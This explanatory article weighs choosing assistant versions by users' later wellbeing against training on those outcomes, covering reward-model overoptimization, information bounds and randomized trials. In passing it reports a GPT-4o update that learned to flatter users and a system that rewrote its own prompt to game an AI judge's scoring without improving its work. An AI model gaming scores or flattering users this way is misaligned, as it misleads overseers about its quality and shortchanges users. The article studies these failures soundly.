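# Users' later wellbeing as a criterion for choosing assistant versions and as a training signal for responses

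## What is the difference between choosing a version by a later outcome and training on that outcome?

A company that runs an AI assistant can find out how its users are doing weeks or months after their conversations, most simply by sending them a short questionnaire. It can use this delayed wellbeing outcome in two ways. In version selection, the company gives a few finished versions of the assistant to different groups of users and releases the version whose users did best. In per-response training, it trains the assistant on each user's outcome, so that the kinds of response that came before good outcomes become more common.

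An assistant version is a fixed combination of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message) and settings. Choosing a version by a later outcome determines which one people get without changing any of them, whereas training on that outcome changes the weights.

### How developers train an assistant

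Developers start with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. At this stage, the model is better at continuing a text than at answering a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a large pretrained model that only had to complete a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then continued with state governors, an internet gambling law and facts about the calendar.

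Post-training, which Lambert divides into three parts, turns such a model into an assistant. During supervised fine-tuning, the model learns the question-and-answer format by imitating example answers. Preference fine-tuning then teaches it which responses people prefer, mostly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The newest part is further reinforcement learning on problems, such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

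OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the reinforcement learning step. Developers give the model a prompt, rate the responses it writes, and adjust the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The rating, called the reward, combines several signals at OpenAI, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. When no program can check a quality, the rating for it usually comes from a reward model, a second model that developers train on people's comparisons of responses to predict which one a person would prefer.

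Nearly all of these rewards apply to a single response. In classic reinforcement learning, an agent balancing a pole on a moving cart acts repeatedly, observing the result and collecting reward after each action. Lambert explains that the usual RLHF setup drops this structure. Each episode is one prompt and one response, the response gets one score, and the next prompt comes from a dataset regardless of what the model just wrote. The reward therefore doesn't account for what happens to the user afterwards.

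Convenience explains much of this. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, point out that judgements from a single session are cheap to collect and easy to optimize. Later outcomes cost more to collect and are harder to optimize. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, add that evidence about long-term effects generally arrives after developers have built the model, and rarely influences its training objectives. These effects are also hard to trace to any particular behaviour of the model, because so much else happens in users' lives.

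A rating is a proxy, or stand-in, for something that developers cannot measure directly, such as whether the response was good for the person who read it. Lambert calls the reward in RLHF "at best a proxy objective". Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its goal once someone optimizes it. For instance, thumbs-up ratings can favour agreeable answers, and this helped produce the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

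### How to measure wellbeing, and what an SD unit is

A later outcome looks like a better target than a thumbs-up because it is closer to what matters. Psychologists already have short questionnaires for measuring wellbeing. The World Health Organization's WHO-5 has five statements, such as "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits", and respondents rate from 0 to 5 how much of the past two weeks each one was true. WHO (2024) multiplies the total by four to get a score from 0 to 100, and suggests 50 as the cutoff below which someone may need further assessment. The Satisfaction With Life Scale also has five items but asks people to judge their life as a whole. It takes about a minute, according to the University of Illinois' *Satisfaction With Life Scale (SWLS)* page, and UC San Diego gives its range as 5 to 35.

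In *UCLA Loneliness Scale (Version 3)*, Russell (1996) found that people's scores on the 20-item scale, taken a year apart, correlated at 0.73. Loneliness is therefore fairly stable, and much of the difference in loneliness between two users at a follow-up will have existed before they used the assistant. Surveying users at the start as well as the end lets a developer account for some of this difference.

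Since the scales have different ranges, researchers often express a difference as a fraction of the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread across people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial of ChatGPT with 981 people that used an eight-item version of the UCLA scale. Scores ran from 1 to 4, and at the start they averaged 2.22 with an SD of 0.77. A difference of 0.05 SD on that scale is about 0.04 points. The average would change by about that much if three users in ten moved one step on one of the eight questions. If scores follow a bell curve, an increase of 0.05 SD would move a person from the 50th percentile to the 52nd.

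These scores are proxies too. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a joint account of research that included the same trial, warns that self-reports might not capture people's true feelings and that meaningful changes may take longer to appear than the studies lasted. The choice of questionnaire also matters. Denton and colleagues count the loss of skills and personal agency among the long-run risks of AI use, but none of the five WHO-5 statements covers either, and a user who had handed most of their thinking to an assistant could still be cheerful, calm and well rested. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues more generally that no single score can settle every question about a user's interests.

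### Choosing a version

Suppose a developer has four candidate versions. They might come from training runs with different mixes of reward, or share the same weights and differ only in their system prompts. For example, one prompt might include an instruction to challenge users more, and another an instruction to point them towards friends and family.

In an A/B test, the developer first assigns users to the four versions at random. If users chose for themselves, lonelier people might choose the warmest version more often and make it look harmful. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any difference beyond chance must come from the versions. Each version has to stay fixed for the next month, because if one changed halfway, nobody could tell which form of it had produced the result. Every group then fills in the same questionnaire, and the developer releases the version with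 the best average, without having scored any individual response.

Parts of this routine are already ordinary practice. OpenAI runs a small A/B test before it releases an update, but it measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and doesn't check later how people are doing. Academic researchers have done that later check. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly assigned people to five strengths of a steering vector, an adjustment to the model's internal activity that turned up or down how strongly the assistant sought a relationship with the user. Participants filled in the WHO-5 and the eight-item loneliness scale beforehand and again after four weeks of daily conversations. A developer could turn this study into version selection just by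 releasing the strength with the best results.

### Training on the responses

Per-response training needs a log. The developer keeps each prompt and each response from users who have agreed to take part, waits the same month and sends the same questionnaire. Each user's result then becomes the reward for the responses which that user received earlier. In the simplest scheme, every response gets

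reward = the user's outcome − the average outcome of all users.

If a user's wellbeing ends the month 0.8 SD above average, every response to that user gets a reward of +0.8, whether it carefully discussed a quarrel with a sister or gave a pasta recipe. If another user loses a parent in the third week and ends the month 1.1 SD below average, every response to that user gets −1.1, including the kind ones. Training then makes the responses to the first user slightly more likely and the responses to the second slightly less likely.

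A single user's later wellbeing is almost no evidence of whether a response helped. Across enough users, though, a kind of response that has no effect on wellbeing will come before good months and bad months equally often, so its rewards will cancel. A kind that helps will come before good months slightly more often, so training will reinforce it. The comparison has to be between different responses to the same sort of prompt, because condolences will usually come before bad months even if they help. Assistants make this comparison possible because they choose their words partly at random, so two people who write about a bereavement may get different replies. This variation allows responses to be compared in the same way that randomly assigning users to versions allows versions to be compared.

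Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each of many responses contributed to one later outcome. Choosing between versions mostly avoids this problem, because a developer can learn that one version's users did better without knowing which of its habits helped. Training on individual responses requires identifying those habits, but the potential benefit is larger because training can produce behaviour that nobody at the company thought of putting into a version. Some of that behaviour might raise questionnaire scores without helping users.

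Waiting for a later outcome also slows training more than it slows selection. Selection needs one wait for each decision. Reinforcement learning normally goes through many rounds of writing responses, scoring them and adjusting the model, with a reward model that can score each response immediately. If the reward is a real outcome one month away, each new round takes another month.

### A running example

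A hypothetical developer will serve to put numbers on both uses. All of its figures are assumptions:

- Each user receives 300 responses from the assistant in a month.
- The developer measures one outcome per user at the end of that month, in units that make its SD across users equal to 1.
- A change in the assistant's behaviour worth finding moves the average outcome by 0.05 SD, if the assistant keeps it up for the whole month.
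- The developer collects 10 million completed follow-ups.

The first figure describes a fairly heavy user. The 981 participants in the trial by Fang and colleagues exchanged more than 300,000 messages in 28 days, or a little over 300 each. If that total includes the participants' own messages, the assistant wrote about half of them. Ordinary use is lighter, at roughly 110 messages a month per weekly user, based on United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, which reports 2.5 billion messages a day from over 700 million weekly users in mid-2025.

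Ten million follow-ups is a generous assumption, but the largest companies could collect that many. IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) reports that a product head at OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion in early November 2026. A developer with that many users would need answers from fewer than one in a hundred of them. But if only one in twenty people invited completed the questionnaire, the developer would have to invite 200 million to get ten million answers.

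The effect of 0.05 SD is the least certain of the four. Spread evenly over 300 responses, it would be less than 0.0002 SD per response. But most messages have little to do with how a person feels. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab found no signs of emotional engagement in the vast majority of the ChatGPT conversations they assessed. A few exchanges therefore probably produce most of any effect, and the developer does not know in advance which ones.

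### A proposal to evaluate first and train later

Anderson and colleagues come closest to proposing both uses in sequence. In a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, they argue that companies should offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode that developers optimize for users' long-term wellbeing instead of their approval of the next response. Developers could use opt-in follow-ups, days or weeks after a conversation, first for evaluation and then, "where validated", as training signals. They also want companies to repeat the same wellbeing evaluations after each major update. A developer that held back an update because its users did worse would be choosing between two versions by a later outcome.

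For the training stage, they describe three kinds of long-horizon signal, each requiring more resources than the last. In their example, a user keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. The comforting reply, that the other person is probably busy, does well in any single comparison, but repeated for weeks, it can keep the user from looking honestly at the situation.

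The easiest signal to collect is a set of per-turn markers, which are features of a response that psychological research links to wellbeing, such as whether it helps the user live with uncertainty instead of explaining it away. Developers can score these markers immediately, without following up with users, so they fit existing training methods. But they are another proxy, and someone must first check them against outcomes that matter.

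Value models require more resources. A value model predicts the eventual outcome from part of a conversation, and a developer can use changes in its forecast as small rewards. If the forecast rises from 0.10 to 0.12 after a response, that response earns 0.02. One such method, potential-based shaping, adds these rewards to the reward for the final outcome. Over a whole conversation, the small rewards add up to the last forecast minus the first, so an assistant gains nothing by lowering the forecast and raising it again. The method therefore makes credit assignment easier without changing which behaviour is best. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot correct a badly chosen outcome.

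Comparing trajectories directly takes the most resources of the three signals. The developer prefers whole conversations that ended in less regret or more clarity over those that ended with the user wishing they had realized something sooner. Nobody has to decide which reply made the difference, but someone has to gather the outcomes over time. This signal is the closest of the three to the log-and-wait procedure above, except that it compares whole conversations instead of single responses.

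The paper also addresses the objection that none of this is feasible because follow-ups are too noisy, sparse and biased to train on and would encourage surveillance. It agrees that measurement is difficult, but argues that the present alternative is to optimize for proxies such as engagement and retention, which may also shape people's lives in the long run without anyone auditing the effect. It calls only for signals that are opt-in, minimal and privacy-preserving.

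This is a persuasive case for measuring outcomes, but a weaker one for training on them. Showing that engagement is a poor target does not show that a noisy questionnaire is a usable one, and the paper does not say what would count as validation or how many follow-ups it would take. The safeguard may also bias the sample, since people who opt into a wellbeing mode and then answer surveys about it may differ from those who do neither.

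## How much optimization pressure does each use apply?

Optimization pressure is how strongly a procedure pushes an assistant towards high scores on a measure. It matters because of Goodhart's law. The term covers both the amount of information users' outcomes contribute to the final model and the distance the model's behaviour moves from where it started.

### Information and distance

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. If a developer uses a follow-up survey to choose between two finished versions, the survey contributes at most one bit to the product.

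The usual measure of distance is KL divergence, which compares how likely the same response is under two models:

KL = the average of ln(new probability ÷ old probability), over the responses that the new model writes.

The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Suppose an assistant used to end half of its replies with a question and now ends 90% of them with one. If nothing else about its replies has changed, it has moved 0.37 nats per reply.

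A model's behaviour can change a lot based on very little information. One bit is enough to decide whether the public gets a blunt assistant or a fawning one. A developer could also change a model's behaviour a lot by adding random noise to its weights, without using anything learned from users.

### What one choice among versions can carry

When a developer uses the survey to choose which of K versions to release, the survey affects the product only through that choice. The choice carries at most log₂ K bits of information, or 2.3 bits for five versions, which is about half the 4.7 bits needed to specify one letter of the alphabet. The limit is the same whether a thousand users answer or ten million, though more answers make the choice more reliable.

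A release veto carries at most one bit of information, and less if the developer rarely uses it. A developer who expects to block one update in ten gets an average of 0.47 bits from each decision.

*Measuring Optimization Power* defines pressure by how improbable the result would be without optimization. That definition gives the same figure, because a random pick would find the best of five versions one time in five, and the base-two logarithm of five is 2.3.

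This limit also caps how misleading the winner's score can be. *How much does your data exploration overfit* (2015) proves that the information used to select a result puts an upper bound on the selection bias, known here as the winner's curse.

### Best-of-n sampling and the distance it moves a model

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to select individual responses. The model writes n responses to the same prompt, a scorer ranks them, and the user sees only the top one. The model's weights stay the same, but the user gets responses from a different distribution.

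The size of the shift follows from a short calculation. Give every possible response a percentile u between 0 and 1 according to its score. An ordinary response is equally likely to land anywhere in that range, so its density is 1. The best of n has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near the top. The KL divergence is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over the winners, or ln n plus (n − 1) times their average ln u. That last average is −1/n, so

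KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Researchers long treated this formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most make the better output certain, which shifts the output distribution by ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with n. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to write the same response twice, as with most long replies.

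| Candidates | Information in the choice, at most (bits) | KL divergence, at most (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 4.3 | 2.05 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 15.9 | 10.00 |

In the running example, a user receives 300 replies a month. If the assistant drafts five replies to every message and sends the highest-scoring one, the distribution of each reply shifts by at most 0.81 nats. These shifts add up across replies, so the limit for the month is about 243 nats.

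The same formula applies to version selection if the five versions are random draws from the developer's usual process. The developer chooses only once in the month, so the limit for the month is 0.81 nats. Even if the five versions are fixed and the comparison is with releasing one of them at random, the limit is still only ln 5, or about 1.6 nats.

If a developer's process produces a manipulative version one time in a hundred, choosing the best of five gives at most a 4.9% chance of releasing one, which is the chance that at least one of the five is manipulative. Best-of-five sampling can likewise raise the frequency of a manipulative kind of reply from 1% to at most 4.9%, but it does this at every message and for every habit that scores well.

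Since the outcome isn't known until a month later, best-of-five sampling would also need a reward model that predicts it. Reinforcement learning against such a model has no fixed limit like the ones in the table. It can keep changing the assistant until the developer stops training or a KL penalty prevents further change.

### How much the outcomes could teach

Distance shows how far a procedure can move the assistant, but not how much users' outcomes can contribute to the direction. In the running example, differences in the assistant's behaviour move a user's outcome by about 0.05 SD, and everything else in the user's life moves it by about 1 SD. Claude Shannon's formula for a noisy signal puts the most that one measurement can reveal at

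½ log₂(1 + signal² ÷ noise²) bits.

With a signal of 0.05 and noise of 1, this comes to 0.0018 bits per user. Ten million follow-ups therefore contain at most about 18,000 bits of information about the effects of the assistant's behaviour.

Even this figure is generous, because it assumes that every follow-up helps answer a new question. If all ten million addressed a single question, such as whether one habit helps, the same formula would give a total of about 7 bits, since the later answers would mostly confirm the earlier ones. If the same overall effect came from 10,000 separate habits, the limit would be about 9,000 bits. Per-response training can approach the full figure only by learning a little about very many habits at once.

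For comparison, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article led by John Schulman, estimates how much information a model absorbs from ordinary reinforcement learning. In the policy-gradient methods that developers commonly use, each update is a direction multiplied by a reward. The direction depends only on what the model wrote, so all new information about the goal comes from the reward. If the reward only marks an attempt right or wrong, it provides at most one bit. One of the article's experiments used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, for a total of at most about 320,000 bits. Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, took 5.3 million attempts, which provided at most 5.3 million bits.

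Ten million wellbeing follow-ups therefore provide about 6% as much information as one modest experiment with school and competition mathematics, which needed no users. At 300 responses per user, the follow-ups provide about six millionths of a bit per response.

Version selection uses even less information, keeping only 2.3 of the 18,000 bits, or about one part in 8,000. It applies little optimization pressure, because 2.3 bits can't describe an elaborate way of raising questionnaire scores without helping anyone. If the assistant has such a trick, it must have come from somewhere else. Selection is also wasteful, because ten million people answer a questionnaire and nearly all the information in their answers about particular responses goes unused.

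The small totals on the training side offer only limited reassurance. Eighteen thousand bits would hold about 2,250 characters of plain text, enough for a page of detailed instructions. The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that models often improve greatly within ten training steps. Its proposed explanation is that pretraining supplies a great many bits that mostly concern other things, while every bit of reward concerns the task, so a strong base model needs relatively few bits of reward to improve.

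The essay assumes that the reward is correct and calls the one bit it provides per attempt "all signal". In the running example, though, only about 0.25% of the variance in the wellbeing score comes from the assistant, so training on it would be far less efficient than training on mathematics. But if the developer collected enough outcomes to overcome the noise, a few thousand bits could change the assistant a lot.

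### The 2022 experiment on overoptimization

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurement of how optimization pressure affects a proxy. The work was done at OpenAI with models of the GPT-3 generation, so the exact numbers are of historical interest, but the design is still standard.

Collecting human judgements at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans and treated its scores as the true ones. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. Finally, they optimized an assistant against one of the smaller models, the proxy, and checked how the large model scored the results.

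The proxy score kept climbing. The true score climbed at first and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that two simple formulas fitted the true score:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets how quickly the true score rises at the start, and β sets how strongly further optimization lowers it. In the best-of-n formula, the true score peaks at half the value of d at which the gain returns to zero. The researchers chose this formula using runs with n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the result of a run with n up to 60,000 (about 10 nats) well.

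Larger proxies and more labels both gave better true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, though, the proxies did little better than chance.

With reinforcement learning, the true score took far more KL to reach its peak, and to fall from it, than with best-of-n. Best-of-n searches close to the original model, so its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts where the previous one ended, and KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. When the researchers plotted the true score against the proxy score rather than KL, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

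Gao and colleagues warned against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across methods. Some changes to a model increase KL without affecting either score, while small, well-targeted changes can alter behaviour substantially with very little increase in KL.

This warning means that 243 nats of reinforcement learning could have a larger or smaller effect on users than 243 nats of best-of-five sampling. The figure can still reasonably be compared with 0.81, because both come from picking the best of five, 0.81 from doing so once for a whole month and 243 from doing so for every reply.

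### What later work confirmed and revised

Researchers have found this rise and fall repeatedly since 2022. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues looked for it in methods that train directly on preference data without a separate reward model (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024). They trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and asked GPT-4 to judge the summaries. Quality again rose and then fell as KL increased, and the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. Models that were allowed to move far from their starting point did best after only a quarter of the training data, then got worse.

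*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) used accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems as the true measure, instead of another model's ratings. Accuracy under ordinary best-of-n sampling still rose and then fell as n grew. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares three reward models at up to 5 nats, which corresponds to 405 responses per prompt under the best-of-n formula. The reward model with the highest scores for its selected responses had the lowest ratings from the independent judge.

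The 2022 experiment left open how the safe distance depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose an answer. If a developer trains a proxy on M comparisons and then lets the model move K nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The K part explains the square root in the 2022 formulas. The log M part means that beyond a certain distance, the data cannot support further gain.

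They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model standing in for the humans, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak score, while a straight line in M explained only 57%. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the results for that proxy show that returns diminish very quickly but don't establish the square root. The evidence for the square root was stronger with the larger proxies. The pattern also held when random noise changed about a third of the labels.

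The distance a model can usefully move grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Ten times as many comparisons would let it move about 2.3 nats further. Nobody has tested this rule on wellbeing outcomes, which are much noisier than comparisons between two responses. If it roughly holds for them, a developer who trained on wellbeing outcomes would have to stop early, and a larger survey would let them train only a little further.

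The true score does not always fall eventually as optimization pressure increases. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that under best-of-n and similar methods, it must follow one of four patterns. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. If optimizing for a wellbeing measure produces the last pattern, even light pressure does harm, and the lighter pressure of version selection only limits the damage.

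*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) strengthens the warning about KL with a small counterexample. It has three equally good, equally likely responses and a scorer that overrates the second. Shifting most of a model's probability to the first response moves the model 0.280 nats and reduces the scorer's average error, while a slight shift towards the second moves it only 0.013 nats but increases the error. The amount of harm depends on where the scorer's mistakes are, and a small shift may be enough to reach one.

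Wahi also observes that limiting an edit's length doesn't limit its effect, since a single line of instructions can change behaviour substantially. Candidate versions can therefore behave very differently even if the only difference between them is a small change to the system prompt.

### How repeated selection becomes a search

A developer can increase selection pressure by testing more candidates, but this is inefficient. Each doubling of the number of candidates adds one bit of selection pressure, and every new candidate needs its own group of users.

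Repeating a choice adds pressure much faster than adding candidates to a single choice. A developer who chooses among five versions every month for a year makes twelve choices, which together provide up to 28 bits of selection. A single choice would need 244 million candidates to provide that much, whereas twelve rounds need 60 because each round can start from the previous winner. In KL terms, twelve rounds allow up to 9.7 nats, about as much as picking the best of 60,000 once.

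Critics of A/B testing compare it to evolution. If a company made random changes to an assistant and kept only those that raised a metric, it would be optimizing for that metric through evolutionary search, even if it never trained on it. Their main concern is retention, meaning whether users keep coming back. An assistant can improve retention by being more useful, but also by agreeing with everything or by ending each answer with a reason to continue. The critics also compare A/B testing to the simplest form of reinforcement learning, in which an attempt that earns a reward of 1 changes the weights and an attempt that earns 0 does not. Releasing an update only if the metric improves follows the same rule on a larger scale.

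The same critics concede that the pressure is low. Each proposed update gets one accept-or-reject decision, which supplies at most one bit, and they doubt that such tests have shaped assistants much so far. Frequent updates could change this. They count 92 changes in October 2025 to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. If a metric had decided whether to accept each one, it would have supplied up to 92 bits that month. A wellbeing outcome measured after four weeks could not guide decisions at that pace unless many tests ran at once, so the delay that makes it awkward to use also limits the pressure.

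The comparison with evolution is weakest on the word "random", because engineers design updates for a purpose and read the results of the last test before they design the next one. They therefore use more information than the choice of a winner contains. The complete ranking of five versions holds up to 6.9 bits, three times as much as the name of the winner. Breakdowns by age, by topic or by how lonely users were at the start hold even more. The limit of log₂ K applies only if the developer uses the outcome solely to choose a version. If a team studies why version three did well and writes five new prompts that exaggerate its best feature, the outcome also shapes the assistant's behaviour. Automating that loop leads to evolution strategies, a family of training methods.

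Wahi describes a case in which this kind of search exploited a measure without any change to the weights. A system in commercial use was revising its own prompt to improve its score from an AI judge. One revision raised the share of explanations that the judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%, mainly by using words that the judge tended to score highly. The system became no more precise at its actual task of identifying defects. An AI judge responds in seconds, so a search can try many prompts against it. Monthly questionnaires allow far fewer attempts but carry the same kind of risk.

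### The pressure that candidates already carry

These limits cover only the optimization that the selection step adds, not what happened to the candidates beforehand, which may be much larger. A candidate trained on a million thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, at up to one bit each, may have absorbed as much as a million bits about what users like in the moment. That assistant is not lightly optimized just because the wellbeing survey used to select it added only 2.3 bits.

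*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes nested optimization, in which a fast inner process optimizes something convenient and a slow outer process, such as a market or natural selection, checks the result against something closer to the real goal. Choosing assistant versions by users' later wellbeing fits this description well, since training on ratings is the fast process and selection by the wellbeing survey is the slow one.

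Choosing among finished candidates applies only a few bits of selection, which can reject a bad candidate but can't remove a trait they all share. The GPT-4o update learned to flatter during training, and the A/B test that followed could only pass or reject it. If all five candidates had come from the same training recipe, choosing by wellbeing survey would still have produced a flattering model. It would have been the least flattering one if flattery leaves people worse off a month later, and perhaps the most flattering one if flattered people give happier answers.

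## How many users does it take to choose among a few versions, and what is gained?

The number of users a developer needs depends mostly on how differently the versions affect people. A few hundred people per version are enough to find one that leaves its users much better off than the others, but tens of thousands may be too few if the versions have nearly the same effect on people. Several randomized trials indicate how large the differences are likely to be.

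### How much versions differ

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* reports the trial that comes closest to version selection. Kirk and colleagues assigned each person one of five versions of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, each steered at a different strength. The assistant was cold and formal at a strength of −1, while at +1 it was warm, joked and claimed experiences of its own. Of the 2,028 British adults who signed up, 1,996 (about 400 for each strength) had at least one conversation, and 1,820 finished. They talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal topics, and the other half debated UK policy.

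After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people liked the warm versions a little less and the cold ones more. Averaged over the month, the moderately warm strength of +0.5 was the most appealing, so a developer choosing by ratings would have released that version.

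Wellbeing hardly differed between users of the warm and cold versions. The researchers combined the WHO-5 and short questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and social connection into one score for emotional health and one for social health. The difference in emotional health was −0.00 SD, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) from −0.05 to 0.05. Social health was 0.04 SD higher with the warm versions, but the interval ran from −0.02 to 0.10, so this difference could easily have been chance.

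These results don't establish that all five versions were equally good for people. The interval for emotional health extends to 0.05 SD in both directions, which is the size of effect considered worth finding in the running example. Users of the warm versions also reported about 6 points more sadness when the week's conversations ended, and about 6 points more intention to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues estimated that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person came to want the assistant more while liking it less. A developer who looked only at the two health scores would have missed these effects and had little reason to prefer any of the five versions.

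The topic of conversation had a clearer effect than the assistant's warmth. People who discussed emotional topics finished with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who debated policy (interval −0.11 to −0.01).

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, found a larger difference between versions that had the same weights. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to one of three versions of GPT-4o or to a control group without AI. The sycophantic version affirmed whatever the user thought, the neutral one offered several perspectives, and the challenging one argued back. Over three weeks and twelve conversations, users of the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral version, a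 difference of 0.20 SD, but users of the sycophantic version spent no less time with other people.

In a separate study, 500 people briefly tried all three versions without knowing which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. A developer who chose by asking users which version they preferred would therefore have released the one that left people less satisfied with their social lives in the longer trial. Measuring a delayed outcome could prevent this kind of mistake.

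In ordinary use, the difference would probably be smaller than 0.20 SD. Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered social satisfaction as an exploratory measure, not a main outcome. With about 340 people per group, only differences of about 0.15 SD or more would be statistically significant, so a true effect of 0.10 SD could reach significance only if chance exaggerated it. The researchers also chose topics on which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because flattery is most likely to matter there. The three versions did not differ in their effect on how good people felt in general.

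In the four-week ChatGPT trial described by OpenAI and MIT Media Lab, a more engaging voice led to no worse outcomes than a neutral voice or plain text.

The effect of having no assistant at all is a useful comparison for these differences. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, about half for two weeks and the rest, the control group, for one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group, and the difference was 0.16 SD two weeks after the ban ended. Emotional state and general wellbeing did not change significantly, but Zhao and colleagues had planned the trial to detect effects of 0.3 SD, so it could have missed small changes in either. The results are also less certain because about 86% of the two-week group completed the main trial's final survey, compared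 with 74% of the control group.

If giving up assistants altogether changes loneliness by only about 0.10 SD, replacing one ordinary version with another will probably change it by less. The difference could be larger, though, if one version made people lonelier and the other made them less lonely.

A product built to improve wellbeing may have a larger effect. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, gave some of 486 American students an app called Flourish, in which a chatbot suggests exercises such as writing down three good things or complimenting a friend. The other students had to wait for the app. After six weeks, positive feelings were 0.33 SD higher in the app group, or about 0.26 SD higher after subtracting that group's slight initial lead. Loneliness fell by about 0.17 SD more in the app group than in the waiting group, while depression, anxiety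 and stress did not change significantly.

These figures come from comparing a specialized app with no app. Versions of a general assistant, which people mostly use for things other than their wellbeing, are unlikely to differ by as much. The students also knew whether they had the app. Two of the six authors work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third advises it and owns shares.

None of these trials shows effects over many months. Ibrahim and colleagues say it is still unknown whether the effects they measured would grow or level off with longer use. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for talking with AI characters, twice, about a year apart. But it did not assign users to versions, so it cannot separate the effects of the product from the reasons people used it. Only 439 of the 1,182 people in the first survey (37.1%) answered the second.

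### How many users a comparison needs

Users' outcomes have a standard deviation (SD) of 1, so the average outcome of n users has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 1/√n. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of √(2/n).

By convention, researchers call a difference significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens by chance in only 5% of comparisons between identical versions. They also usually want 80% power, meaning that if a real difference exists, four out of five such experiments would find it. For that, the real difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Setting the difference d equal to 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives

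users per version = 15.7 ÷ d².

Halving the difference therefore quadruples the number of users.

| Difference to detect (SD) | Users per version | Users per version after adjusting for starting scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 393 | 183 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 733 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 2,930 |
| 0.02 | 39,250 | 18,300 |

The last column shows how much the number of users needed falls if the developer also surveys everyone before the test. If starting and final scores have a correlation of r, the starting scores account for a fraction r² of the variation in the final ones. Adjusting for starting scores therefore multiplies the number of users needed by 1 − r². The table uses Russell's correlation of 0.73 for loneliness scores a year apart, which cuts the number by just over half. Scores a month apart are probably more strongly correlated, so the reduction could be larger.

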